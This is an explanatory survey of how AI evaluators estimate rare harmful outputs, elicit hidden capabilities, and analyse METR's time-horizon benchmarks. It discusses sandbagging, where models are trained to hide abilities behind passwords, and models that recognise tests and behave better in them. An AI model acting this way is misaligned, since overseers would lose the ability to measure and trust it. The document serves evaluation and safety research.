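Later work moved from single tokens to whole harmful responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response, but it produced at least one harmful response to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times. The researchers then built less safe versions of each model, sampled from those, and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from brute-force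 sampling of the original models, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Importance sampling can badly underestimate how often a model behaves harmfully if the less safe version used for sampling rarely shows one kind of harmful behaviour. In an invented example, a model gives one kind of harmful answer once in 100,000 responses, and a less safe version gives it half the time. Each such answer is 50,000 times more likely from the less safe version, so it gets a weight of 1/50,000. The estimate is then 0.5/50,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct. But the original model also gives a second kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, while the less safe version gives it perhaps once in a million. In a thousand samples from the less safe version, the evaluators will almost certainly see only the first kind. Their estimate of the total rate will be 11 times too low, and nothing in the sample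 will look wrong. The method is still unbiased in theory, because on the rare occasions when the second kind appears, its large weight makes the estimate far too high.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) try to prevent this by training the less safe version to make the event more likely while staying close to the original model. They tested the method on events whose probabilities they could check, such as the appearance of particular tokens, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

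Evaluators can also extrapolate from the less safe version instead of reweighting. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a 4-billion-parameter model with a less safe variant in different proportions. As the blend moved towards the original, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in roughly a straight line, so they measured the rate where failures were common and extended the line to the original model. This identified which requests the original would sometimes comply with, using up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. They warn that the line may not be straight for other models or behaviours. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gets both an extrapolated and a reweighted estimate from the same batch of runs. The two estimates depend on different assumptions, so a large gap between them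 suggests that at least one is unreliable. Both could still miss a kind of failure that never appeared in the batch.

These methods need few runs but more access than most outside evaluators have. Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights to build their less safe versions. False alarms from automatic graders also matter more when failures are rare. If one response in 10,000 is a failure, even a grader with 99.9% specificity raises about ten false alarms for every real failure.

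### Searching for failures

Most developers look for rare failures by designed search, in which human testers (a red team) or automated auditors try to provoke them. A search can find failures far sooner than random testing would, and the developer can then fix them. But *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains, for ordinary software, that an example of a failure shows it is possible but doesn't show whether it happens more often than a set limit. Jones and colleagues add that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong areas.

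A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that such a result doesn't show that the risk is low, because results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available. Kaur shows that interpreting a failed search requires knowing how likely the search is to succeed against both unsafe and acceptably safe models. Suppose it has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptably safe one. One failed search is then as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark meant to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the chances are 90% and 85%, even five failed searches are weaker evidence than one failed search in the first case. These figures are illustrative, and to get real figures evaluators would have to try the search on models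 already known to be safe or unsafe.

Evaluators can both collect examples of a rare failure and estimate its rate if they control how they choose what to test. Suppose a developer has 100,000 logged conversations, and a filter marks 1,000 of them as risky. The evaluators test a random 500 from the risky group and a random 500 from the rest, and find 50 failures in the first group and one in the second. The raw failure rate is 5.1%, but each risky conversation in the test represents 2 in the log, and each ordinary one represents 198. The weighted estimate is (50 × 2 + 1 × 198)/100,000, or about 0.3%. Oversampling risky conversations produced plenty of failures to study, but the rate is still very uncertain because the single failure in the ordinary group contributes more to the estimate than the other 50 together.

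*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares several designs of this type on language models that write code, judging each by the failures it finds and by how well it estimates the overall failure rate. When a design adapts as results come in, the selection probabilities change, so the weights must be updated to match.

An auditor who invents new queries can't use such weights, because nobody knows how likely real users are to send each one. Importance sampling works better for a model's outputs than for its inputs, because the model assigns an exact probability to every possible response. For inputs, Wu and Hilton avoided the problem by using artificial text with known probabilities.

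### When the forecast breaks down

Tail extrapolation is most likely to fail when there is a second cause of failure that the test never sampled. In the earlier example, the forecast was about six failures in ten million uses. Suppose that one query in 10,000 is of a different kind, perhaps in a language missing from the test, and that the model fails on half of these. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case its ten highest scores would give the same line as before. But ten million uses would include about 1,000 such queries, and the model would fail on about 500 of them.

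Evaluators who have seen several kinds of failure can estimate the probability of encountering a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the number of failure types seen exactly once to put an upper bound on the total probability of unseen types. The idea goes back to methods for estimating how many species a naturalist has yet to find. If three types each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the probability that the next session shows a new type is roughly 3 in 3,000, and the upper bound is a little higher to allow for chance. A test with no failures has no such types to count, so this approach can't improve on the zero-failure bound.

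Users who adapt cause a different problem. Jones and colleagues assume that queries arrive independently from a fixed distribution, but people who want a harmful answer will repeat and share whatever works. In the example, the riskiest of ten million queries gets a harmful response 2.3% of the time, so one person sending it once would probably not get one. If 10,000 people copied it and each sent it once, they would get about 230 harmful responses, many times the forecast for the entire deployment.

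The mix of queries can also shift without anyone meaning harm, for instance when a developer sells the model to a new kind of customer. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. They had another model reword 309 such requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. They then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request appeared in both groups, worded differently. The experiment therefore supports forecasts for new phrasings of familiar requests more than for new requests. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would also undermine the forecast, even if the queries were the same.

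Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as real queries come in. This would catch gradual shifts and some new causes of failure. This method suits harms that a developer can tolerate in small numbers while fixing the model, but not those where the first failure would be a catastrophe.

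## What does deliberate elicitation reveal that a cheap test run misses?

Forecasts of rare failures start from how a model behaves under test conditions. A different prompt, better tools or a longer run can greatly change even its ordinary performance. Evaluators run elicitation experiments to measure that change.

### An elicitation experiment, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises its standard checklist for these experiments in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds advice on dividing up the tasks. For the developer with 100 practice computers to break into, their combined guidance gives roughly this procedure.

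1. Choose the actor of concern. Malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and their computing power. The developer might worry about an amateur with a chat window, or about a well-funded group that builds its own scaffold.
2. Split the tasks. The Network suggests 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final test. The developer sets aside 3, 72 and 25 computers, and nobody looks at the last 25 until the tuning is finished.
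3. Measure a baseline with plain instructions and default settings.
4. Run a small pilot to catch crashes and recording errors before paying for the full experiment.
5. Fix plain failures. Evaluators who read the transcripts may find that the model refused the task, misunderstood the instructions, or gave its answer in a format that the grader couldn't read. None of these is good evidence about its hacking ability.
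6. Search for something better. Evaluators can ask the model to plan or to break up the task, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. They record what they tried, including what didn't help.
7. Run the best configuration on the 25 untouched computers and report that score.

According to the Network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is reporting results on the same data used for tuning. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts that each have a true success rate of 30%. On 72 computers, each prompt's score has a standard error of about 5 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 40% on average, and the developer will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

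The final test removes this bias, but with 25 computers, its standard error is about 9 points. That is precise enough to confirm a jump from 20% to 60%, but not one from 20% to 30%. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, because tuning depends on the number of tasks, not their share of the total.

AISI cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

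### What larger token budgets revealed

A token limit is one of the easiest conditions to change. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. It also used earlier AISI results from two cyber tests. In one, ten models attempted 71 separate hacking tasks. In the other, The Last Ones, five models attempted a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network.

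The researchers used simple methods. They raised the token limit, let the model replace its earlier work with a summary when it ran short of memory, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. One version of the experiment told the model whether each answer was right, while the other confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain over results under the limits that evaluators usually set, with both versions combined.

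| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
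| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two programming benchmarks gained little partly because their usual limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts the comparison at 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the limit is raised to 10 million. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual limit, even though it was small.

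The mathematics result is fragile because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 points. They also credited each attempt with its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Some of the measured ability therefore depends on someone being able to recognise the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points when the model was told which answers were right, and 8.3 points when it wasn't.

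Results in hacking were clearer. All ten models were still improving on the separate hacking tasks when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

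Readers of other evaluations often can't tell whether a low token limit affected the score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of results on their five main benchmarks, and 42 did not state a token limit. Other settings often go unreported too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21% of full papers that tested reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on.

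### Why a limit stops the longest tasks first

For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time.

The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, so 30 million tokens is 25,000 tokens per minute of expert time. At that rate, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would stop a model before it finished any task that takes an expert more than 100 minutes. A ten-minute task would need only a tenth of that limit.

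AISI measured how the token limit affects the time horizon for hacking, defined as the length of task, in human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon therefore rose about sevenfold with 20 times the tokens. It should have risen about 20-fold if tokens were the only obstacle, so the models must also fail long tasks for other reasons. However, the relationship between human time and tokens is loose, and AISI has tested it only in software and hacking. AISI's estimate of that relationship also excludes tasks that no model solved, which may need far more tokens.

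Low limits on how long models can run hide more of what newer models can do. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, and solved them more consistently on five. They needed significantly fewer tokens per solution on only four. So the main advance was in what the models could eventually solve, which evaluators can see only if they let the models run long enough.

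The token limit changes estimates of how fast AI is advancing. Using a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the time horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, it found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times for these models as 40 to 50 days with the larger limit and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Adding the same correction to every model's score would not fix the trend, because the newest models need the largest correction.

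McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed token budget among ten separate attempts and counted a success if any attempt succeeded. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but newer models tended to gain less from it than older ones on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, so an evaluator who relied on repeated short runs would have underestimated these newer models.

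### When a second team tested the same models

The jump from 5% to 71% that Barnett and Thiergart cite came from a dispute over a benchmark. In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests of whether models can find and exploit flaws in programs. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that, in their present state, they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. It gave the model a program's source code and asked for a single input that would break it. The model couldn't run the program or write out its reasoning. Their system, Naptime, let models reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked automatically whether an attack had worked.

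The table compares the two set-ups on the buffer overflow tests, with 20 attempts per task in each. A score of 1 means complete success on every task, and partial solutions earn partial credit.

| Model | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Small details of the prompt mattered too. Meta's instructions never mentioned that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score in Naptime rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

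In a second set of tests, on more advanced memory errors, part of the improvement from better elicitation came from exploiting faulty tasks. The best score in Meta's paper was 0.24, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 in Naptime. But some of the programs had an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55, still well above the 0.32 it achieved in 20 attempts with the original prompt.

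None of this made the models of 2024 dangerous. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that a real attacker has to find where to look in a large system, while each test program was small and certain to contain a flaw. Meta's practical conclusion may have been right, but its test results were not good evidence for it.

A smaller disagreement arose over RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks designed by METR. On part of it, METR got a score of 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic later got only 0.21 from the same model and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. The gap between the two teams was ten times the gap between the two models. Better elicitation is the obvious explanation, although differences in how each team ran the tasks could also have contributed. Anyone who compared METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 with Anthropic's score for Sonnet 3.7 would have concluded that the newer model was less capable.

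### Safety scores depend on the set-up too

A capability test targets the best a model can do, but a test of conduct has no such natural target, because a model may behave well in one product and badly in another. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much the set-up matters by running six models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, producing 60,112 graded answers in total.

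Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than 1 percentage point. One had the model reason in steps, and the other used several copies of the model. The third, map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. This usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the copies answered open-ended questions instead.

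Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Without the answer options, safety scores were 4.8 points higher on the bias benchmark and 19.6 points higher on the sycophancy benchmark. Scores on MMLU, included for comparison, were 9.2 points lower. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model graded the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and grading and don't show that removing the options makes a model safer.

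The averages also hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An analyst who subtracted 7.3 points from every model's direct score would have adjusted Llama 4's score in the wrong direction. Gringras concludes that evaluators have to test each configuration they care about.

Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build much of the testing software, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work. The benchmarks measure fairly mild misbehaviour, so the study doesn't show whether tests for deliberate deception depend on the set-up in the same way.

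### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Sandbagging makes elicitation harder because the model fails deliberately. It also makes the results hard to judge, since evaluators who raise a model's score from 30% to 50% don't know whether they have found all of the hidden ability or only part.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tests elicitation methods on models whose hidden abilities are known. The researchers trained language models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They used standard "password-locking" for some models and a new method based on circuit-breaking for others, which made the ability harder to recover. They then tried to elicit the ability without the password.

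On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals as it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning (further training) recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining methods improved the results, but the study recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access it requires.

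If evaluators had only tried prompts, they would have been right about the multiple-choice ability and wrong about the coding one. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something it didn't know, so improvement after training doesn't prove that the model was hiding an ability. Evaluators could check for this by giving the same training to a similar model known to lack the ability. If a few examples greatly improve the suspected model and barely help the other, concealment is the more likely explanation. Even then, success with planted abilities may not carry over to a model that has learned to sandbag for itself, because it might conceal an ability differently from any model researchers have built.

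### Could a statistical model have predicted the gap?

A curve of success against tokens works well within the range of budgets tested and takes little extra effort. If a model solves a task after 12 million tokens of a 50-million-token run, evaluators can count the task as a failure at 10 million and a success at 20 million without another run. They only have to assume that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. AISI already fits such curves to estimate time horizons at several token limits.

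Extending the curve beyond the tested range is riskier. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 24% with 2 million and 28% with 4 million. If each doubling keeps adding 4 points, it will solve about 43% with 50 million, but it may stop improving long before that. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of the later ones. An evaluator who expected the later models to level off at the same point would have set the token limit too low for most of them.

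The design of the test also affects what a curve can predict. No run finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a curve fitted to those results would have stayed at zero. Counting how many of the 32 steps a model completes lets evaluators extrapolate from short runs, though a single difficult step could still block all further progress. AISI calls predicting high-budget performance from low-budget runs an open question and is working on it. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether models still solve new tasks as the token limit rises.

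A token curve doesn't show how a model would score with a tool it wasn't given. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.02 with one attempt to 0.12 with 10 and 0.20 with 20. All of these successes were partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further attempts using that prompt. With a debugger and room to reason, the same model reached 1.00 in 10 attempts.

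Adding a fixed safety margin to every score works only if past elicitation gaps resemble the next one. In the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with Meta's prompt. Naptime raised the first score by 0.02 and the second by 0.80, and no formula that used only the original scores could have predicted both gains. Across the four models, the average gap was 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.45. A margin of the average plus two standard deviations would be larger than the entire scale, so evaluators would have to assume that any model might be capable of a perfect score.

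A better formula would use other facts about the model. Glazunov and Brand suspect that a model needs a certain level of ability to use complicated tools well, which would explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo gained so little. With enough past experiments, a hierarchical statistical model could use such facts to estimate a margin for each case. But the data would have to come from elicitation experiments, including some on models similar to the new one. Evaluators might then elicit fully on a fifth of their tasks and predict the results on the rest, though only for techniques that somebody had already tried.

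### Objections to elicitation

Barnett and Thiergart object that tests give only lower bounds on ability. The objection applies to elicitation too, and McFadyen and colleagues call their own results a conservative lower bound. This limitation matters most when the score stays below a danger threshold. Evaluators can then strengthen the case for safety by showing that the score stopped rising as the budget grew, that a second team couldn't improve on it, and that fine-tuning didn't help either. Such evidence doesn't prove that the ability is absent, but it may be enough where the likely attackers are amateurs.

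Critics can also object that the result depends on who does the work. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. It tries to reduce this dependence with a checklist and a rule that researchers report negative as well as positive results. Teams could also measure their skill by trying to recover abilities that someone else has planted in a model, as in *The Elicitation Game*. A test run without deliberate elicitation also depends on somebody's choice of prompt and settings, usually made with much less effort.

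The opposite worry is that evaluators will do more than any real actor would. A criminal may not know how to build a scaffold and can't fine-tune a model whose weights are secret. Some methods give the model help it wouldn't have in practice. McFadyen and colleagues note that telling a model whether its answer is correct is realistic when a program can check the result, as with computer code, but less so for open-ended questions that require expert judgement.

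This is a good reason to report results at several levels of effort. Results at small budgets show what a casual user could achieve, and results at large budgets show what a well-funded group could. Evaluators should be careful about dismissing the large-budget results. In the study with Irregular, a hacking attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, which most criminals could afford. As token prices fall, methods that only a government could afford when a model is released may become affordable to ordinary users while the model is still in use.

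## Can better analysis make up for tasks that are too few or too easy?

Longer runs and better tools raise a model's score only while the test still has tasks the model fails. Once the best models solve nearly everything, evaluators need either harder tasks, which are slow and expensive to make, or a statistical method that gets more information from their existing tasks. METR's time horizon is useful for comparing these two approaches, because METR has enlarged its set of tasks and several people have reanalysed results from the same set.

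### How METR calculates a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of its task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

1. Skilled people attempt a task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody attempted or completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.
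2. The AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's probability of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

4. METR reads the horizon off the curve. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

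This is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. METR chooses the *h* and β that maximise the weighted log-likelihood,

sum of *w* × (*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*))

where *S* is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded and *w* is the task's weight. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar ones, and each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

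METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap. A program draws task families at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve, repeats the process many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks were in the suite, but it doesn't account for errors in the task lengths or the shape of the curve.

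METR also reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = *h*(1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is calculated from *h* and β, not measured separately. With an *h* of 12 hours, it is about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6 and about 2.1 hours if β is 0.8. In an article on the limits of the method, METR points out that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. A more flexible curve would fix this, but there aren't enough tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters.

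Higher reliability is even harder to measure. METR thinks a 99% horizon would need about 300 very diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The zero-failure bound gives a similar number, since about 300 successes in a row are needed to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time. The share of broken tasks would also have to be far below 1%, or every model would appear to fall short of 99%.

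### What easy tasks contribute

Most of the suite's tasks are now easy for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded about 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. On a logistic curve with a known slope, the information that one attempt provides about the horizon is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.02 when *p* is 98%, so the 82 short tasks provide only as much information as six or seven tasks that the model solves half the time.

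Short tasks can still distort the result, because METR has to estimate the slope as well. Suppose a model with a 12-hour horizon fails a one-minute task. The probability of this failure is about 1 in 720 if the curve has a slope of 1, but about 1 in 50 if the slope is 0.6. The fit will strongly favour the shallower curve, even if the failure was a slip unrelated to the task's length.

In a technical note of March 2026, METR changed the data, as a test, so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve could be steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

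### Reanalysing Claude Opus 4.6

METR wrote the note after finding a mistake in its own analysis. Until 3 March 2026, its software used regularization, subtracting a penalty for steep slopes from the log-likelihood, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Because a strong model passes most of the tasks, a shallower curve through its results falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

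The note also reports METR's results from fitting eleven reasonable alternatives to the usual curve. Some kept the logistic shape but gave every AI model the same slope, or assumed that even a perfect model would fail one attempt in 200. Others used curves with thicker tails, or averaged the results of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold between methods and the 80% horizon about twofold. Estimates for most other models varied less, because more of the tasks were near the limit of their ability.

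Cross-validation did not clearly show which curve was best. METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best, but several others came close, including the original. Most of the predictions were for tasks much shorter than 12 hours, so a curve can do well on this test and still be wrong about the longest tasks.

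METR also repeated the analysis without the 34 publicly available tasks, in case models had seen them in training. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in the suite. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, whereas the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine and suspects that the drop only shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

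| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

METR concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. Reasonable changes to the method generally kept the horizon within the original confidence interval, but this is partly because the interval is wide, often extending by a factor of two in each direction. An evaluator who wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could do a full day's work would get different answers from the first and last rows of the table.

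### Errors in the human times

The noise correction in the table accounts for errors in the task lengths. METR compared different people's times on the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. It found that about 80% of single attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four.

Errors in the recorded task lengths don't simply cancel out. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths probably include many whose lengths researchers overestimated or that people happened to do slowly, so a model that solves them looks better than it is. When METR capped task lengths at 8 hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

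METR then tried a method called simulation and extrapolation, or SIMEX, which works backwards from the effect of making the data worse.

1. Multiply the task lengths by random factors, so that the data contain more noise than before.
2. Refit the time horizon on 200 of these datasets for each level of added noise.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the relationship between added noise and the horizon.
4. Extend the curve in the other direction, to the point where the original noise would be gone.

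For Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies that doubling the noise would raise the horizon by about 57% on average, so removing the noise should lower it by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Several curves that had disagreed before the correction gave horizons between about 7 and 8 hours after it.

Nobody can check the method's last step without timing more people, because that is the only way to get less noisy data. The effect of noise on the horizon also varied widely, and doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR could not rule out a true reduction in the horizon anywhere between 0% and 60%.

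SIMEX also assumes that the errors are random. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined what would happen if they were all in the same direction. Including random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

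There are reasons to expect some systematic error. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But when someone gives up after eight hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours. ErnestScribbler found that using this evidence would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Other errors may make the horizons too high. In its article on limitations, METR acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired.

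Some of the researchers' estimates of task length also look doubtful. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task, supplied by the contributor, that nobody completed under METR's timed conditions. Its estimated length was therefore based mainly on the time reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if that time was longer. METR's dataset listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

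When the contributor dropped all the tasks with estimated lengths from METR's 2025 data, the overall trend barely changed, possibly because the AI models of the time almost never solved those tasks. That explanation doesn't apply to models that solve most of the long tasks, so the 2025 check now provides little reassurance.

### Why the trend is more reliable than the horizons

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. This makes sense because if every task is really twice as long as its label, every model's horizon doubles, and the number of doublings between an early model and a late one stays the same.

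The argument fails if the error depends on task length. Suppose the best horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If METR has the right lengths for its short tasks but its 8-hour tasks take only 4 hours, the true rise is two doublings, or one every six months. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern about the faster progress METR measured in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no measured times. ErnestScribbler identifies a related problem that can't be checked with public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, its estimates of how long those tasks take would be too low, and the doubling time could be wrong.

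So analysis of the existing data supports a claim about the pace of progress much better than it supports the claim that one model has a horizon of 12 hours. Safety decisions about a particular model usually depend on the second kind of claim.

### What better statistical models found

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether difficulty for AI models rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR's curve assumes, rather than trying to correct the horizons for errors. They refitted the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks using a flexible curve with the same shape for every model. One version also estimated a separate difficulty for each task and allowed tasks in the same family to be unusually hard or easy together.

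Task difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's models also predicted held-out results better than METR's curve did. These gains came from analysis alone, and they change how one should read the chart of past progress. They were possible because the suite has plenty of tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. There are far fewer tasks at the longest lengths for fitting the flexible curve.

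Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon as the human time at which a model's average success rate, over tasks drawn from a specified distribution, equals 50%. METR has never had a rigid rule for which tasks belong in its suite, so the distribution is partly a matter of judgement, and no choice of curve can solve that problem.

An independent Bayesian reanalysis of Time Horizon 1.1 shows how little the data constrain forecasts. It used an item response model in which a task's difficulty depends partly on how long it takes people and partly on a random term. Four curves for the growth of ability over time fitted the results almost equally well. In one, the horizon doubled at a steady rate, in two, the doublings sped up, and in the fourth, progress levelled off. The accelerating curves soon reached tasks that take people a month, while the levelling one almost never did.

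A METR researcher replied that data going back to GPT-2, from 2019, would fit a steady or slightly accelerating curve better than the other two. When the reanalysis was extended to those earlier models, all four curves still fitted about equally well. The extra data on weaker models did little to show which curve the strongest models would follow.

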